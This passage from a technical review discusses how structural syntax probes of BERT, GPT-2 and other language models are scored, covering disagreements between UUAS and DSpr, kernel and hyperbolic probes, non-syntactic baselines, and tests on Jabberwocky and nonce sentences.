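Later work has not settled on one score. In 2021 Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe on DSpr and the perceptron probe on UUAS, because the two probes optimize for different things. This is fair to each probe, but readers can't tell from the scores which is better. They also wrote that evaluating a language model's knowledge of syntax takes more than training a probe as if it were a parser.

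Among the 2026 papers, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* describes UUAS as the usual way to score a probe, while *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* reports both scores. The second paper bases its conclusions on how one probe's distances change between grammatical conditions, so they depend less on which score better measures a probe's overall quality.

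### The case for distances

Hewitt and Manning said they were testing an extremely strict notion of syntactic knowledge, in which the vectors encode the tree distance between every pair of words. They acknowledged that their study was limited to that hypothesis, and they did not present distance as the best measure of syntax in general. On this view, DSpr is worth reporting because it provides evidence about that hypothesis, whatever its merits as a parsing score.

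The hypothesis is strict in that perfect distances guarantee a perfect tree, but this relationship holds only for perfect scores. In seven of the nine languages, the probe with the better DSpr had the worse UUAS. If DSpr were simply a harder version of UUAS, the same probe would usually have scored better on both. For imperfect probes, then, the two metrics measure different things, and a high DSpr is not a greater achievement than a high UUAS.

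DSpr also tests only the order of the distances, but the hypothesis is about their size too. The average error on new sentences, calculated in the same way as the training loss, would test the hypothesis more directly.

Their linguistic argument is that tree distance can explain subject-verb agreement, because the verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any noun in between. In "the dogs near the house bark", for example, the verb agrees with "dogs", although "house" is closer to it in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning are right, but finding the right links is enough in a sentence like this one. The path from "bark" to "house" runs through "dogs", so the minimum spanning tree can match the gold tree only if "bark" is at least as close to "dogs" as it is to "house".

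*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* offers a better example for the case against UUAS. Hewitt tried four sentences with more and more nouns between the subject and the verb. The predicted trees contained mistakes that he says no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, yet the subject and verb stayed close together. UUAS would penalize those mistakes and give the subject–verb link no special weight. DSpr would not isolate that link either, since it combines the pair with all the others. To study agreement, it would make more sense to compare the relevant distances directly.

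Hewitt and Manning also mention some useful properties of their probe: its distances are never negative, they are the same in both directions, and researchers can ask how many dimensions the tree needs. The perceptron probe has these properties too, because they come from the matrix. They are reasons to use a distance, but not to train on the distance between every pair of words.

Their argument about arbitrary choices of head has a similar problem. It applies to a probe that predicts heads, but the perceptron probe also ignores direction, so reversing a link affects neither probe. Conventions still matter when they change which words are linked.

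Kulmizev and colleagues provide some evidence on how much annotation conventions matter. They trained structural probes for distance and depth in 13 languages on two versions of the same treebanks, Universal Dependencies and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, a variant that makes words like "from" and "has" heads. They combined the two probes to produce directed trees. At BERT's seventh layer, UAS was 3 points higher on average for Universal Dependencies, and in Italian and Japanese the advantage in the middle layers was more than 10 points. Full parsers did almost equally well on both versions, with an average UAS of 89.9 and 89.6. A probe's results evidently depend on the convention even when it is trained on distances. Some of the difference may come from the depth probe, though, because UAS also depends on direction.

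### Do the trees arise by themselves?

Hall Maudslay and colleagues accepted their reviewer's objection to using trees in training, but thought it applied equally to the structural probe. Both probes learn from the same gold answers, but their losses make different assumptions. The perceptron loss compares one tree with another, so training assumes that the answer is a tree. The structural probe's loss checks each pair of words separately, and its predictions for a new sentence need not be consistent with any tree. If they were, that would be a genuine finding about the vectors.

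Mathematicians have an exact test for this kind of consistency, the four-point condition. For any four words $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$, take the three sums

$$d(a,b)+d(c,e),\qquad d(a,c)+d(b,e),\qquad d(a,e)+d(b,c)$$

A table of distances fits some tree if and only if the two largest sums are equal for every choice of four words. The tree's links may have any length, and it may branch at points that are not words. With real vectors, one would measure how close these two sums are to equal.

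Neither UUAS nor DSpr measures this. Prim's algorithm produces a tree from any table of distances, even one of random numbers, so a structural probe's output is always turned into a tree before its UUAS is calculated. The reviewer's worry about imposing trees therefore applies to the scoring of both probes, even if it applies to the training of only one.

A control with random trees would help separate what the word vectors contain from what a probe memorizes in training. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) trains structural probes on randomly generated trees to see how much they memorize. A random tree is unrelated to the sentence's word vectors, so a probe can learn the random trees it was trained on but can't predict those of new sentences. The nine-language comparison did not include this control, but running it with both losses would show whether searching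 for trees makes memorization easier.

### One model, one layer and no test of capacity

The choice of layer may matter even more than the choice of loss. The nine-language comparison used the twelfth layer of multilingual BERT, but Chi and colleagues recovered the most accurate trees from the seventh or eighth layer in all the languages they examined, and Kulmizev and colleagues also found that these layers did best.

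Later figures suggest how much this could lower the structural probe's scores. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) followed the 2020 design in six of the languages and used the ordinary structural probe as the baseline for a kernel version. In English, the ordinary probe scored 58.0% UUAS and 0.74 DSpr from the final layer, while Chi and colleagues report 80.1% and 0.82. In Finnish, the two UUAS figures are 59.9% and 76.3%. The English UUAS gap of 22 points is about twice the 11.1-point gap between the two losses.

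The studies differ in other ways, so the layer may not explain the whole gap. The limit of 12,000 sentences is probably not the main reason, because accuracy changed very little overall when Kulmizev and colleagues cut all their treebanks to 3,664 sentences.

The ranking of the probes could differ in the middle layers. If the vectors there fit the tree distances more closely, a probe that tries to match every distance may give up fewer correct links, and the perceptron probe's lead on UUAS might shrink. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell later trained both probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, choosing the best layer for each. But they scored each probe with a different metric, so their results do not show whether the reversal happens with those models.

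Hall Maudslay and colleagues also did not test probe capacity, that is, whether the perceptron probe learns more from the training trees themselves than the structural probe does. The usual check is selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random answers. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2022) notes that switching to selectivity can reverse a ranking of representations that otherwise holds across different probes. He adds that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. White and colleagues go further, saying that selectivity does not apply to reconstructing trees because its control tasks assign random answers to word types, not sentences.

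A simpler check would have been to train both probes on vectors without context. Hewitt and Manning did this for the structural probe, to make sure that it could not learn to parse from just any informative vectors, and it did not substantially beat a baseline that links each word to the next. The nine-language comparison has no such check for the perceptron probe, so some of that probe's lead on UUAS could come from regularities it learned from the training trees.

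## Other probes and layers on which the two scores disagree

Reversals like the one in the nine-language comparison also occur with other probes, and even between two layers tested with the same probe, which suggests that the reversal isn't just a quirk of the perceptron loss. The two scores agree more often than they disagree, and most of the reversals are small.

### Kernel distances

White and colleagues suspected that the structural probe was held back by being linear. BERT might well store syntax in a form that no single matrix can extract. A neural network could look for such a form, but it would have many more parameters than the structural probe, so the comparison would be unfair. They used kernels instead. A kernel $\kappa$ measures how similar two word vectors are after the matrix $B$ has transformed them, and a suitable kernel also defines a distance:

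$$d_\kappa(i,j)^2 = \kappa(i,i) - 2\kappa(i,j) + \kappa(j,j)$$

If $\kappa$ is the ordinary dot product, this is the structural probe's distance. The polynomial kernel adds a constant to the dot product and raises the result to a power, which lets the probe combine dimensions of the vectors by multiplying them. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

$$\kappa(i,j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

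It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$. All these probes have the same number of parameters, but they may not have the same capacity.

The test covered six of the nine languages, again with the final layer of multilingual BERT.

| Language | UUAS: linear | polynomial | RBF | DSpr: linear | polynomial | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
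| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | **60.99** | 0.674 | 0.575 | **0.694** |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | **62.77** | 0.738 | **0.764** | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | **63.08** | **0.756** | 0.740 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | **71.87** | **0.703** | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | **56.96** | 0.512 | **0.578** | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | **61.67** | 0.678 | 0.642 | **0.684** |

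The RBF probe has the best UUAS in all six languages but the best DSpr in only two, Basque and Turkish. Compared with the linear probe, it gains 4.2 points of UUAS on average. Its average DSpr is almost unchanged (up 0.001), but its DSpr is 0.011 to 0.018 lower in English, Finnish and Korean. The UUAS gains are statistically significant in every language. White and colleagues report no such tests for DSpr, so it is less certain that the losses are real.

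### Why the RBF probe favours links

White and colleagues' explanation starts from the formula for the RBF distance, which simplifies to

$$d_\kappa(i,j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The squared RBF distance can never exceed 2, however far apart the words are, whereas tree distances can be much larger. It also levels off. With $\sigma = 1$, moving two words from 1 to 2 units apart raises it by 0.94, but moving them from 3 to 4 units apart raises it by only 0.02. Pairs that are already far apart therefore provide almost no training signal, and the probe mainly fits near neighbours. This helps UUAS more than DSpr, which counts all pairs.

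The upper limit has a further consequence. Every unlinked pair has a tree distance of at least 2, so the predicted distance is always too short, and the absolute error is simply the tree distance minus the predicted distance. Adding up the errors gives

$$\frac{1}{|s|^2}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{linked}}\bigl|1-d_\kappa(i,j)\bigr| \;-\; \sum_{\text{unlinked}} d_\kappa(i,j)\Bigr) + \text{constant}$$

The tree distances of unlinked pairs appear only in the constant, so replacing a gold distance of 2 with 7 would not change the matrix that training finds. (The same is true if the loss uses squared RBF distances, since these have a limit of 2.) White and colleagues kept the structural probe's loss, but with the kernel it trains the probe only on which pairs are linked. Training pushes linked words toward distance 1 and all other pairs as far apart as possible, much like the near-or-far pattern that Hall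 Maudslay and colleagues described for the perceptron probe.

The RBF probe orders distances surprisingly well, with a DSpr of 0.72 in English, although nothing in its training distinguished a pair of words two links apart from a pair seven links apart. The order has to come from the word vectors, together with the limits that a single matrix places on the distances between them. Some of it may reflect word order.

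### Is the syntax encoded non-linearly?

White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least some of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They pointed out that the RBF kernel resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which weights words by the exponential of a dot product. If all the transformed vectors have length 1, the RBF kernel is proportional to the exponential of their dot product. They took this similarity as a reason to think that syntax occupies an RBF-like space that attention can use.

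The UUAS results don't support that conclusion, because the RBF distance always rises with the ordinary distance. For any given matrix, the two distances rank word pairs in the same order, so they produce the same minimum spanning tree and the same DSpr, apart from any ties caused by rounding. Ordinary linear distances computed with the English RBF probe's matrix would still give a UUAS of 62.77%. A linear probe could have found those trees, but training with its loss produced a different matrix.

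The improvement therefore comes from training, not from greater expressive power in the kernel. The upper limit on distances may account for only part of it. White and colleagues also used regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss to keep the matrix's values small or its rank low, and their main results don't separate its effect from the kernel's. Regularization might help explain why the RBF probe beat the linear one on both scores in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, which would not be expected from a simple trade-off between links and distances.

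The polynomial kernel is a better test of non-linearity. Its distances depend on where the two vectors are as well as on the gap between them, so it can rank pairs in an order that no linear probe could produce. Its distances also have no upper limit, so its loss still distinguishes a tree distance of 2 from one of 7. It scored higher than the linear probe on both metrics in English and Tamil, and lower on both in the other four languages. Any evidence of non-linear encoding in the table is therefore limited to English and Tamil.

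White and colleagues also tried a sigmoid kernel, which has an upper limit like the RBF kernel's. It did worse than the linear probe on both scores in all six languages. An upper limit is evidently not enough to raise UUAS, although the sigmoid kernel is known to be hard to tune.

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, report that they could not reproduce the kernel probes and designed simpler ones, which transform each word's vector before measuring distances. On the final layer of English BERT, their RBF probe had a UUAS of 69.71%, compared with 66.65% for the linear probe. On BERT-large the gap was only 0.67 points. They did not report DSpr, so we can't tell whether it would have reversed the ranking.

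They did conclude that UUAS is not a sufficient measure of a probe, and suggested that it should penalize false links. But UUAS already does this indirectly. The predicted and gold trees of a sentence have the same number of links, so each false link means a gold link is missing.

### Layers 15 and 16 of BERT-large

The scores can also disagree when the probe and its loss stay the same. In Hewitt and Manning's results on the Penn Treebank, layer 15 of BERT-large has a higher UUAS than layer 16 (82.5% against 81.7%) but a lower DSpr (0.86 against 0.87).

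Both gaps are tiny. The first is eight links in a thousand. The second is 0.01, the smallest difference that two decimal places can show, and before rounding it could have been anything from almost 0 to almost 0.02. The results also have no error bars, so these two rows alone are weak evidence that the layers differ.

Some support comes from *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, which trained the ordinary structural probe on each of BERT-large's 24 layers, using a different English treebank. UUAS was highest at layer 15 and DSpr at layer 17. The standard deviation of DSpr over six training runs was 0.001, so a true gap of 0.01 would be larger than training noise. UUAS probably does peak slightly earlier than DSpr in this model, but choosing between these layers makes little difference to either score.

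The same paper mainly proposed an orthogonal probe, which first rotates the word vectors and then rescales each dimension separately. Any matrix $B$ can be broken down into a rotation, a rescaling and a second rotation, and the second rotation can be dropped because it changes no distances. The orthogonal probe can therefore produce the same distances as the ordinary one, and its scores were almost identical, with a UUAS of 82.47% against 82.29% and a DSpr of 0.842 against 0.843. The difference in DSpr is not statistically significant, so this reversal should not be counted as a disagreement between the two scores.

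Sharing the rotation between several tasks had a clearer effect. When the probe also had to predict word positions, distances in a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings, and distances in random trees, its UUAS fell to 80.72% and its DSpr to 0.833. Adding depth tasks lowered UUAS by another 1.7 points but DSpr by only 0.001, so a researcher who looked only at DSpr would have concluded that the depth tasks did no harm.

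### A probe that raises both scores

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses a probe that measures distances in hyperbolic space instead of Euclidean space. The volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius in hyperbolic space, but only as a power of the radius in Euclidean space. The number of nodes in a branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space has more room to keep branches apart. The probe maps word vectors into a 64-dimensional hyperbolic ball and, like the structural probe, is trained on the distance between every pair of words. The Euclidean figures below are Hewitt and Manning's. ELMo is a language model that predates BERT.

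| Vectors | UUAS: Euclidean | UUAS: hyperbolic | DSpr: Euclidean | DSpr: hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Both scores rise for all four sets of vectors. As the researchers made the space less curved, the scores approached those of the Euclidean probe, which suggests that the curvature caused the rise. Unlike the RBF kernel, hyperbolic distance can change the order of the pairs even with the same matrix, so the hyperbolic probe can produce trees that the structural probe cannot.

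The two scores also no longer disagree about layers 15 and 16, because layer 16 is now ahead on both. So the claim that layer 15 is better at links depends on the probe's geometry as well as on BERT-large.

A gain on both scores is stronger evidence of a better probe than a gain on one, because the probe can't have given up accuracy on distances to gain accuracy on links. But it doesn't show where the extra accuracy comes from. Chen and colleagues argue that Euclidean probes underestimate how much syntax BERT encodes, but a more flexible probe might also have learned more from the training trees.

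### How often the scores agree

Chi and colleagues provide the largest set of comparisons with both scores. For each of 11 languages, they trained structural probes on four sources: the language itself, all 11 languages together, the ten other languages, and the single best other language. Comparing the sources in pairs gives six comparisons per language, or 66 in total. The two scores agree on 65 of these, and in the other, for Spanish, the two sources tie on DSpr.

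| Comparison | Source | Higher UUAS | Higher DSpr | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF or linear kernel, 6 languages | White and colleagues | RBF in 6 | RBF in 3 | In 3 of 6 |
| Polynomial or linear kernel, 6 languages | White and colleagues | Polynomial in 2 | Polynomial in the same 2 | In all 6 |
| Layer 15 or 16, Euclidean probe | Hewitt and Manning | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | No, but the gaps are tiny |
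| Layer 15 or 16, hyperbolic probe | Chen and colleagues | Layer 16 | Layer 16 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic or Euclidean probe, 4 sets of vectors | Chen and colleagues | Hyperbolic in 4 | Hyperbolic in 4 | In all 4 |
| Orthogonal or ordinary probe | *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* | Orthogonal, by 0.18 points | Ordinary, by 0.001 | Effectively tied |
| Four sources of training data, 11 languages | Chi and colleagues | Same order | Same order | In 65 of 66, with one tie |

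These rows are not a random sample of probing studies, so they don't give a general rate of disagreement. In these rows, both scores move in the same direction when the training data gets better or worse, and when the distance function changes but the loss stays sensitive to every tree distance. The clear reversals, in the RBF and perceptron probes, occur when the loss stops distinguishing between unlinked pairs.

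Comparisons between languages are less orderly. In Chi and colleagues' results, English scores 7.3 points higher than Arabic on UUAS but 0.005 lower on DSpr. The five Western European languages (a group in which they include Czech) show larger gains over the baselines than the other languages on UUAS, but slightly smaller gains on DSpr. The loss was the same throughout, so it can't be the only cause of the disagreement. Differences in tree shape may contribute, since they affect the maximum possible DSpr.

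### What the scores leave open about the language model

A probe's objective can hide information that is present in the vectors. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the lines between linked words point the same way when the grammatical relation is the same. It measures how often two links with the same relation are more alike in direction than two with different relations, so guessing would give 50%. The untransformed vectors scored 80%, but the score fell to 74% after the structural probe's transformation. A "polar" probe, trained on both distances and relations, reached 95%.

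The structural probe discarded some of the information about relations because its loss didn't penalize doing so. Researchers who had only that probe might have wrongly concluded that the model represents relations rather poorly. Similarly, the RBF probe's lower DSpr in English doesn't mean that the vectors contain less information about distance, because the linear and polynomial probes extracted more from the same vectors.

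There is little evidence on whether the scores agree for recent language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* plots both scores for each layer of 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Both rise to a plateau in the middle layers and decline towards the output, so they agree at least on the broad pattern across layers. This pattern depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. *Derivational Probing* (2025) finds no decline in UUAS in BERT's later layers, and attributes this to using a weighted average of each layer and all the layers below it.

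Other studies report only one kind of score. For example, Agarwal and colleagues used attachment scores, and *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) used Spearman correlation, though it looked for graphs of meaning instead of syntax trees. Both scores would be easy to report for any probe that predicts distances, because they can be computed from the same predictions.

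Both scores can miss consistent differences between constructions. The study of 13 models also measured the distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause, which are one link apart in the gold tree in every condition. Compared with "What did she see him eat?", the two words were closer together in questions like "What did she think he ate?" and farther apart in ones like "What did she expect him to eat?". Both differences appeared in most layers of all 13 models. The shifts were typically between 0.1 and 0.3, and shifts of that size change UUAS or DSpr only if they change the order of the distances within a sentence. Two models could therefore have the same UUAS and DSpr but represent these clauses differently.

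## Scores of baselines without syntax, and of sentences made of invented words

A UUAS of 60% or a DSpr of 0.7 means little until we know what a guess that ignores grammar would score. Word order and word identity alone recover part of most trees, because many words depend on a neighbour and main verbs tend to be near the centre of the tree. Researchers measure that part with baselines, and only the amount by which a probe's score exceeds them can count as evidence that a language model's vectors contain a tree.

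### What word order and word identity can earn

Hewitt and Manning scored four baselines on the Penn Treebank alongside ELMo and BERT. The simplest joins each word to the next in a left-to-right chain and needs no vectors. The other three train the structural probe on vectors that contain useful information about words but no parse. The first of these uses ELMo's lowest layer, which computes a word's vector from its spelling alone. The second gives each word a weighted average of these vectors across the sentence, halving the weight with each word of distance. The third, which is the strongest baseline, passes the vectors through a recurrent layer with untrained random weights, which reads the sentence word by word in both directions.

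| Baseline or model | What it has to go on | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's lowest layer | Word identity | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Chain | Word order | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| Decaying average | Word identity and nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Random recurrent layer | Word identity and order, mixed at random | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | Trained vectors | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The vectors from ELMo's lowest layer do much worse than the chain on UUAS, partly because a word that occurs twice has the same vector both times. The probe therefore puts the two copies at distance 0, and the minimum spanning tree joins them. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", two of the tree's seven links join the three copies of "the", so UUAS cannot exceed 71%. DSpr is less affected, because knowing that verbs are usually central and articles peripheral helps to rank the distances from any word, even if the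 vectors don't show which article belongs to which noun. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe supports this explanation, since it picked the right root from these vectors in 54.3% of sentences, compared with 2.9% for the chain.

The random recurrent layer closes a third of the gap between the chain and BERT-large on UUAS, but about half of it on DSpr. Even a network that has learned nothing about sentences can reach a DSpr of 0.73, which may sound respectable.

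BERT-large closes about the same share of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score on both metrics, 52% on DSpr and 54% on UUAS, although the gap seems smaller on DSpr (0.27, compared with 40.2 points of UUAS). The DSpr share would be somewhat higher if we measured it against the true maximum, which is below 1 because of ties. Word order and random mixing therefore raise DSpr more than UUAS, but neither metric has a clear advantage once we subtract the strongest baseline.

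With the random recurrent layer, Hewitt and Manning's probe scores 10.9 points higher than the chain, which weakens their argument that the probe can't learn to parse from just any informative vectors. They found that the trees it produced from this layer were mostly chains with simple deviations, which the probe presumably learned from the training trees.

### Baselines that change places

Chi and colleagues ran a similar check in 11 languages. For their untrained network, they reset the attention layers of multilingual BERT to random values and kept its original word and position vectors. This network scored higher than the chain on DSpr in all 11 languages, but the chain scored higher on UUAS in four: Arabic (57.1% against 49.8%), Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese.

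The two scores can therefore rank two baselines differently, even when neither baseline has learned any syntax. A likely reason is that the structural probe's training fits the untrained network's vectors to every tree distance, which helps directly with DSpr but only indirectly with UUAS.

The averages over the 11 languages resemble the English results. The untrained network's UUAS is 17% of the way from the chain's to the trained model's, and its DSpr is 35% of the way. On both scores, the trained model closes about half of the gap between the stronger baseline in each language and a perfect score.

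Baselines also matter when comparing languages. With multilingual BERT, UUAS is higher for Arabic than for Chinese (72.8% against 66.3%), but the stronger baseline, a chain, already finds 57.1% of the Arabic links and only 44.2% of the Chinese ones. The trained model therefore gains more over the baseline in Chinese (22.1 points) than in Arabic (15.7), although the raw scores alone would suggest that it represents Arabic syntax better.

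Baselines without syntax can also help show whether a new probe finds more syntax in the vectors or is just better at parsing. Chen and colleagues argue that a good probe should do well on vectors that contain syntax and badly on vectors that don't. On ELMo's lowest layer, their hyperbolic probe had a UUAS of 25.8%, slightly below the Euclidean probe's 26.8%, and the same DSpr of 0.44. This is some evidence that its higher scores on BERT didn't come from extra flexibility, but these vectors lack position and context, so even a very flexible probe would have had little to work with. The random recurrent layer would have been a harder test, but they didn't include it.

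Some recent studies report scores without such a baseline. The lowest peak scores in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* are about the same as those of Chi and colleagues' untrained network in English, which had a UUAS of 57.4% and a DSpr of 0.659. The two studies' set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but scores this low are not by themselves evidence that a model's vectors contain more syntax than an untrained network's.

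Another way to use the chain is to check whether a probe's trees resemble it more than they resemble the gold trees. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) did this, using UUAS, for models that learn from recordings instead of text. The probe's trees were eventually closer to the gold trees than to the chain in every model trained on speech, but closer to the chain in a model trained on other sounds. The comparison helps because a middling UUAS can come from either a chain with a few corrections or gold trees with scattered mistakes.

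*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* uses a different control, a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words shuffled. This model can learn which words tend to occur together but little about their order. None of the paper's results reappeared in it, so the results probably don't come from word association alone.

### Real trees with invented words

A language model that beats an untrained network has learned something useful for finding trees, but what it learned may not be grammar. Someone who knew only that dogs chase cats could guess most of the links in "the dog chased the cat". Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tried to remove this kind of help by testing probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

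The test sentences came from an English treebank, with their nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by invented words. The invented words came from a database of 358,534 one-syllable English nonwords, limited to a small subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility. Hand-written rules added regular endings, which produced 1,361 different words. Each replacement matched the original word's detailed part of speech, such as plural noun. Function words and the tree stayed the same. For example, "The dogs chase the cat" might become "the blicks snarg the drobe".

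The researchers trained the structural and perceptron probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They then tested the probes on 1,398 sentences, each in an ordinary and a Jabberwocky version. They reasoned that a probe that had learned to extract syntax should do equally well on both.

Two of their baselines ignore the words, so they score the same on both versions. Path links each position to the next in a left-to-right chain. Majority builds a tree from the links between positions that are most common in training sentences of the same length. For the few sentences longer than 40 words, it uses the chain. The researchers also trained the probes on vectors without context, including each model's lowest layer and Fast+Pos, which joins ready-made FastText word vectors to BERT's position vectors.

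On the Jabberwocky sentences, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. All three still beat every baseline, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of Fast+Pos. With the structural probe, the models' DSpr leads were already small. BERT's lead over Majority fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell behind Majority, scoring 0.580, slightly below the chain's 0.584.

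The conclusion about GPT-2 therefore depends on the probe and metric. With the perceptron probe and UUAS, its vectors still help to find trees when the words are meaningless, but with the structural probe and DSpr, they are no more useful than joining neighbouring words. In the second case GPT-2 clearly no longer scores higher than the chain, though the gap of 0.004 is too small to show that it is worse.

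Hall Maudslay and Cotterell report that BERT's lead fell by 53%, but that percentage depends on the baseline. BERT's DSpr fell by 0.041 whichever baseline we use. That drop is a smaller share of its lead over the chain than of its lead over Majority, because the chain scores lower. The drop in DSpr is also hard to compare with the 15.4-point drop in UUAS, because the two scores have different scales and baselines.

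### Why the experiment can't rank the metrics

Because the study scored each probe on only one metric, GPT-2's poor result could come from the metric, the structural probe's training, or both. Scoring each probe on the other metric too would show, for example, whether GPT-2 also scores below the chain baseline when the structural probe is evaluated with UUAS.

The cause of the drops is also unclear. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they make no claim about how much syntax the language models know. The probes were trained on the vectors of real words, so their scores may have dropped because they couldn't handle unfamiliar vectors. The researchers say that judging the models fairly would require training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences as well, but they didn't have enough invented words to do this.

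The way they handled word pieces may have made this problem worse. When a model split a word into several pieces, they used only the first piece's vector, and models are more likely to split invented words than common real ones. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for the first piece contains nothing about later pieces. If the ending of an invented word is in a later piece, the probe can't use it to tell a noun from a verb. BERT and RoBERTa read in both directions, so their vector for the first piece can contain information about the ending. This might explain some of GPT-2's difficulty, but they did not test this.

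Replacing words with invented ones also removes some grammatical information. English speakers know that "sleep" rarely takes an object and that "put" needs one, but they can't tell whether "snarg" takes one. In other sentences, the correct tree depends on meaning. "With a fork" belongs to the verb in "ate the pizza with a fork", and "with olives" belongs to the noun in "ate the pizza with olives". If invented words replace the verb and both nouns, either analysis is grammatical, but only the original one counts as correct in the treebank. Even a perfect parser would lose points on such sentences, so we shouldn't expect a probe that has learned only syntax to score as well on invented words as on real ones.

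There is some evidence that unlikely word combinations are not the main cause. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) measured surprisal, which is higher the less probability a language model assigns to a word in its context. In ordinary English text, surprisal had little or no effect on whether a probe found a word's links. The researchers therefore expect probes to transfer better to nonsense than to long or deeply nested dependencies. Ordinary text contains few sentences as strange as Jabberwocky, so this is an extrapolation, but later experiments with real words support it.

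### Nonsense made of real words

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2024) produced nonsense sentences by exchanging real words. Their program replaces a noun, name, verb, adjective or adverb only with a word that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, it replaces a verb that has an object with another verb that can take one. The program also adjusts endings and articles, so when "bicycle" replaces "apple", "an" becomes "a". The resulting sentences, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", are grammatical but make no sense.

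They made such treebanks in five languages. They trained Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' labelled version of the structural probe on ordinary sentences, then tested it on these treebanks. The table shows UAS for multilingual BERT and for a baseline that uses only the model's lowest layer, which has no information from the surrounding words. The lead is the difference between the two scores.

| Language | BERT: ordinary | BERT: nonsense | Baseline: ordinary | Baseline: nonsense | Lead: ordinary | Lead: nonsense |
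|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 45.6 | 42.1 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 49.7 | 44.2 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 46.6 | 43.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |

UAS falls by 3 to 4 points in four languages and by 7 in Arabic. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe keeps most of its performance and does learn syntax independently of meaning. The baseline results strengthen their case. The baseline loses almost as much as BERT does, so BERT's average lead barely changes, from 27.9 points to 27.7. That lead is the part of the score that depends on context, which is where we would expect to find a parse.

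Some of the loss may be due to grammatical mistakes in the test sentences rather than their lack of meaning. In small samples, native speakers judged 78% of the English sentences to be grammatical, 73% of the German ones and 87% of the French ones.

The rules for choosing replacements have a large effect. When the program matched words by part of speech and ignored their place in the tree, English UAS fell to 66.0%, raising the total loss from 3.8 points to 8.2. In German, the loss rose only from 3.4 to 4.7. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also matched words by part of speech alone, so their larger drop may come partly from verbs in unsuitable settings, as well as from unfamiliar word forms.

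GPT-2 does better here than its DSpr on Jabberwocky would suggest. With a 12-layer version, the English UAS fell from 53.1% to 49.5%, the same 3.6-point loss as RoBERTa. But GPT-2 started much lower and lost more than RoBERTa on relation labels. The multilingual model mGPT, which also reads from left to right, lost more UAS than multilingual BERT in all five languages. Arps and colleagues attribute this difference to mGPT's one-sided context.

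In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) tested probes that look for the phrases in a sentence instead of its dependency links. Scores for four language models also stayed high on a nonsense version of the Penn Treebank.

*Seeing Syntax* (Dumpala, Arps and colleagues, 2024) reused the English nonsense treebank and reported UUAS. On these nonsense sentences, which are made of real words, UUAS fell from 75.3% to 72.1% for the middle layer of RoBERTa-base. It fell from 55.1% to 52.9% for the lowest layer, which serves as the baseline, so the middle layer's lead shrank by only one point, from 20.2 to 19.2. The middle layer's drop of about 3 points compares with 15 for invented words in the Jabberwocky study. The two studies used different probes and model sizes, but both drew their sentences from the same English treebank.

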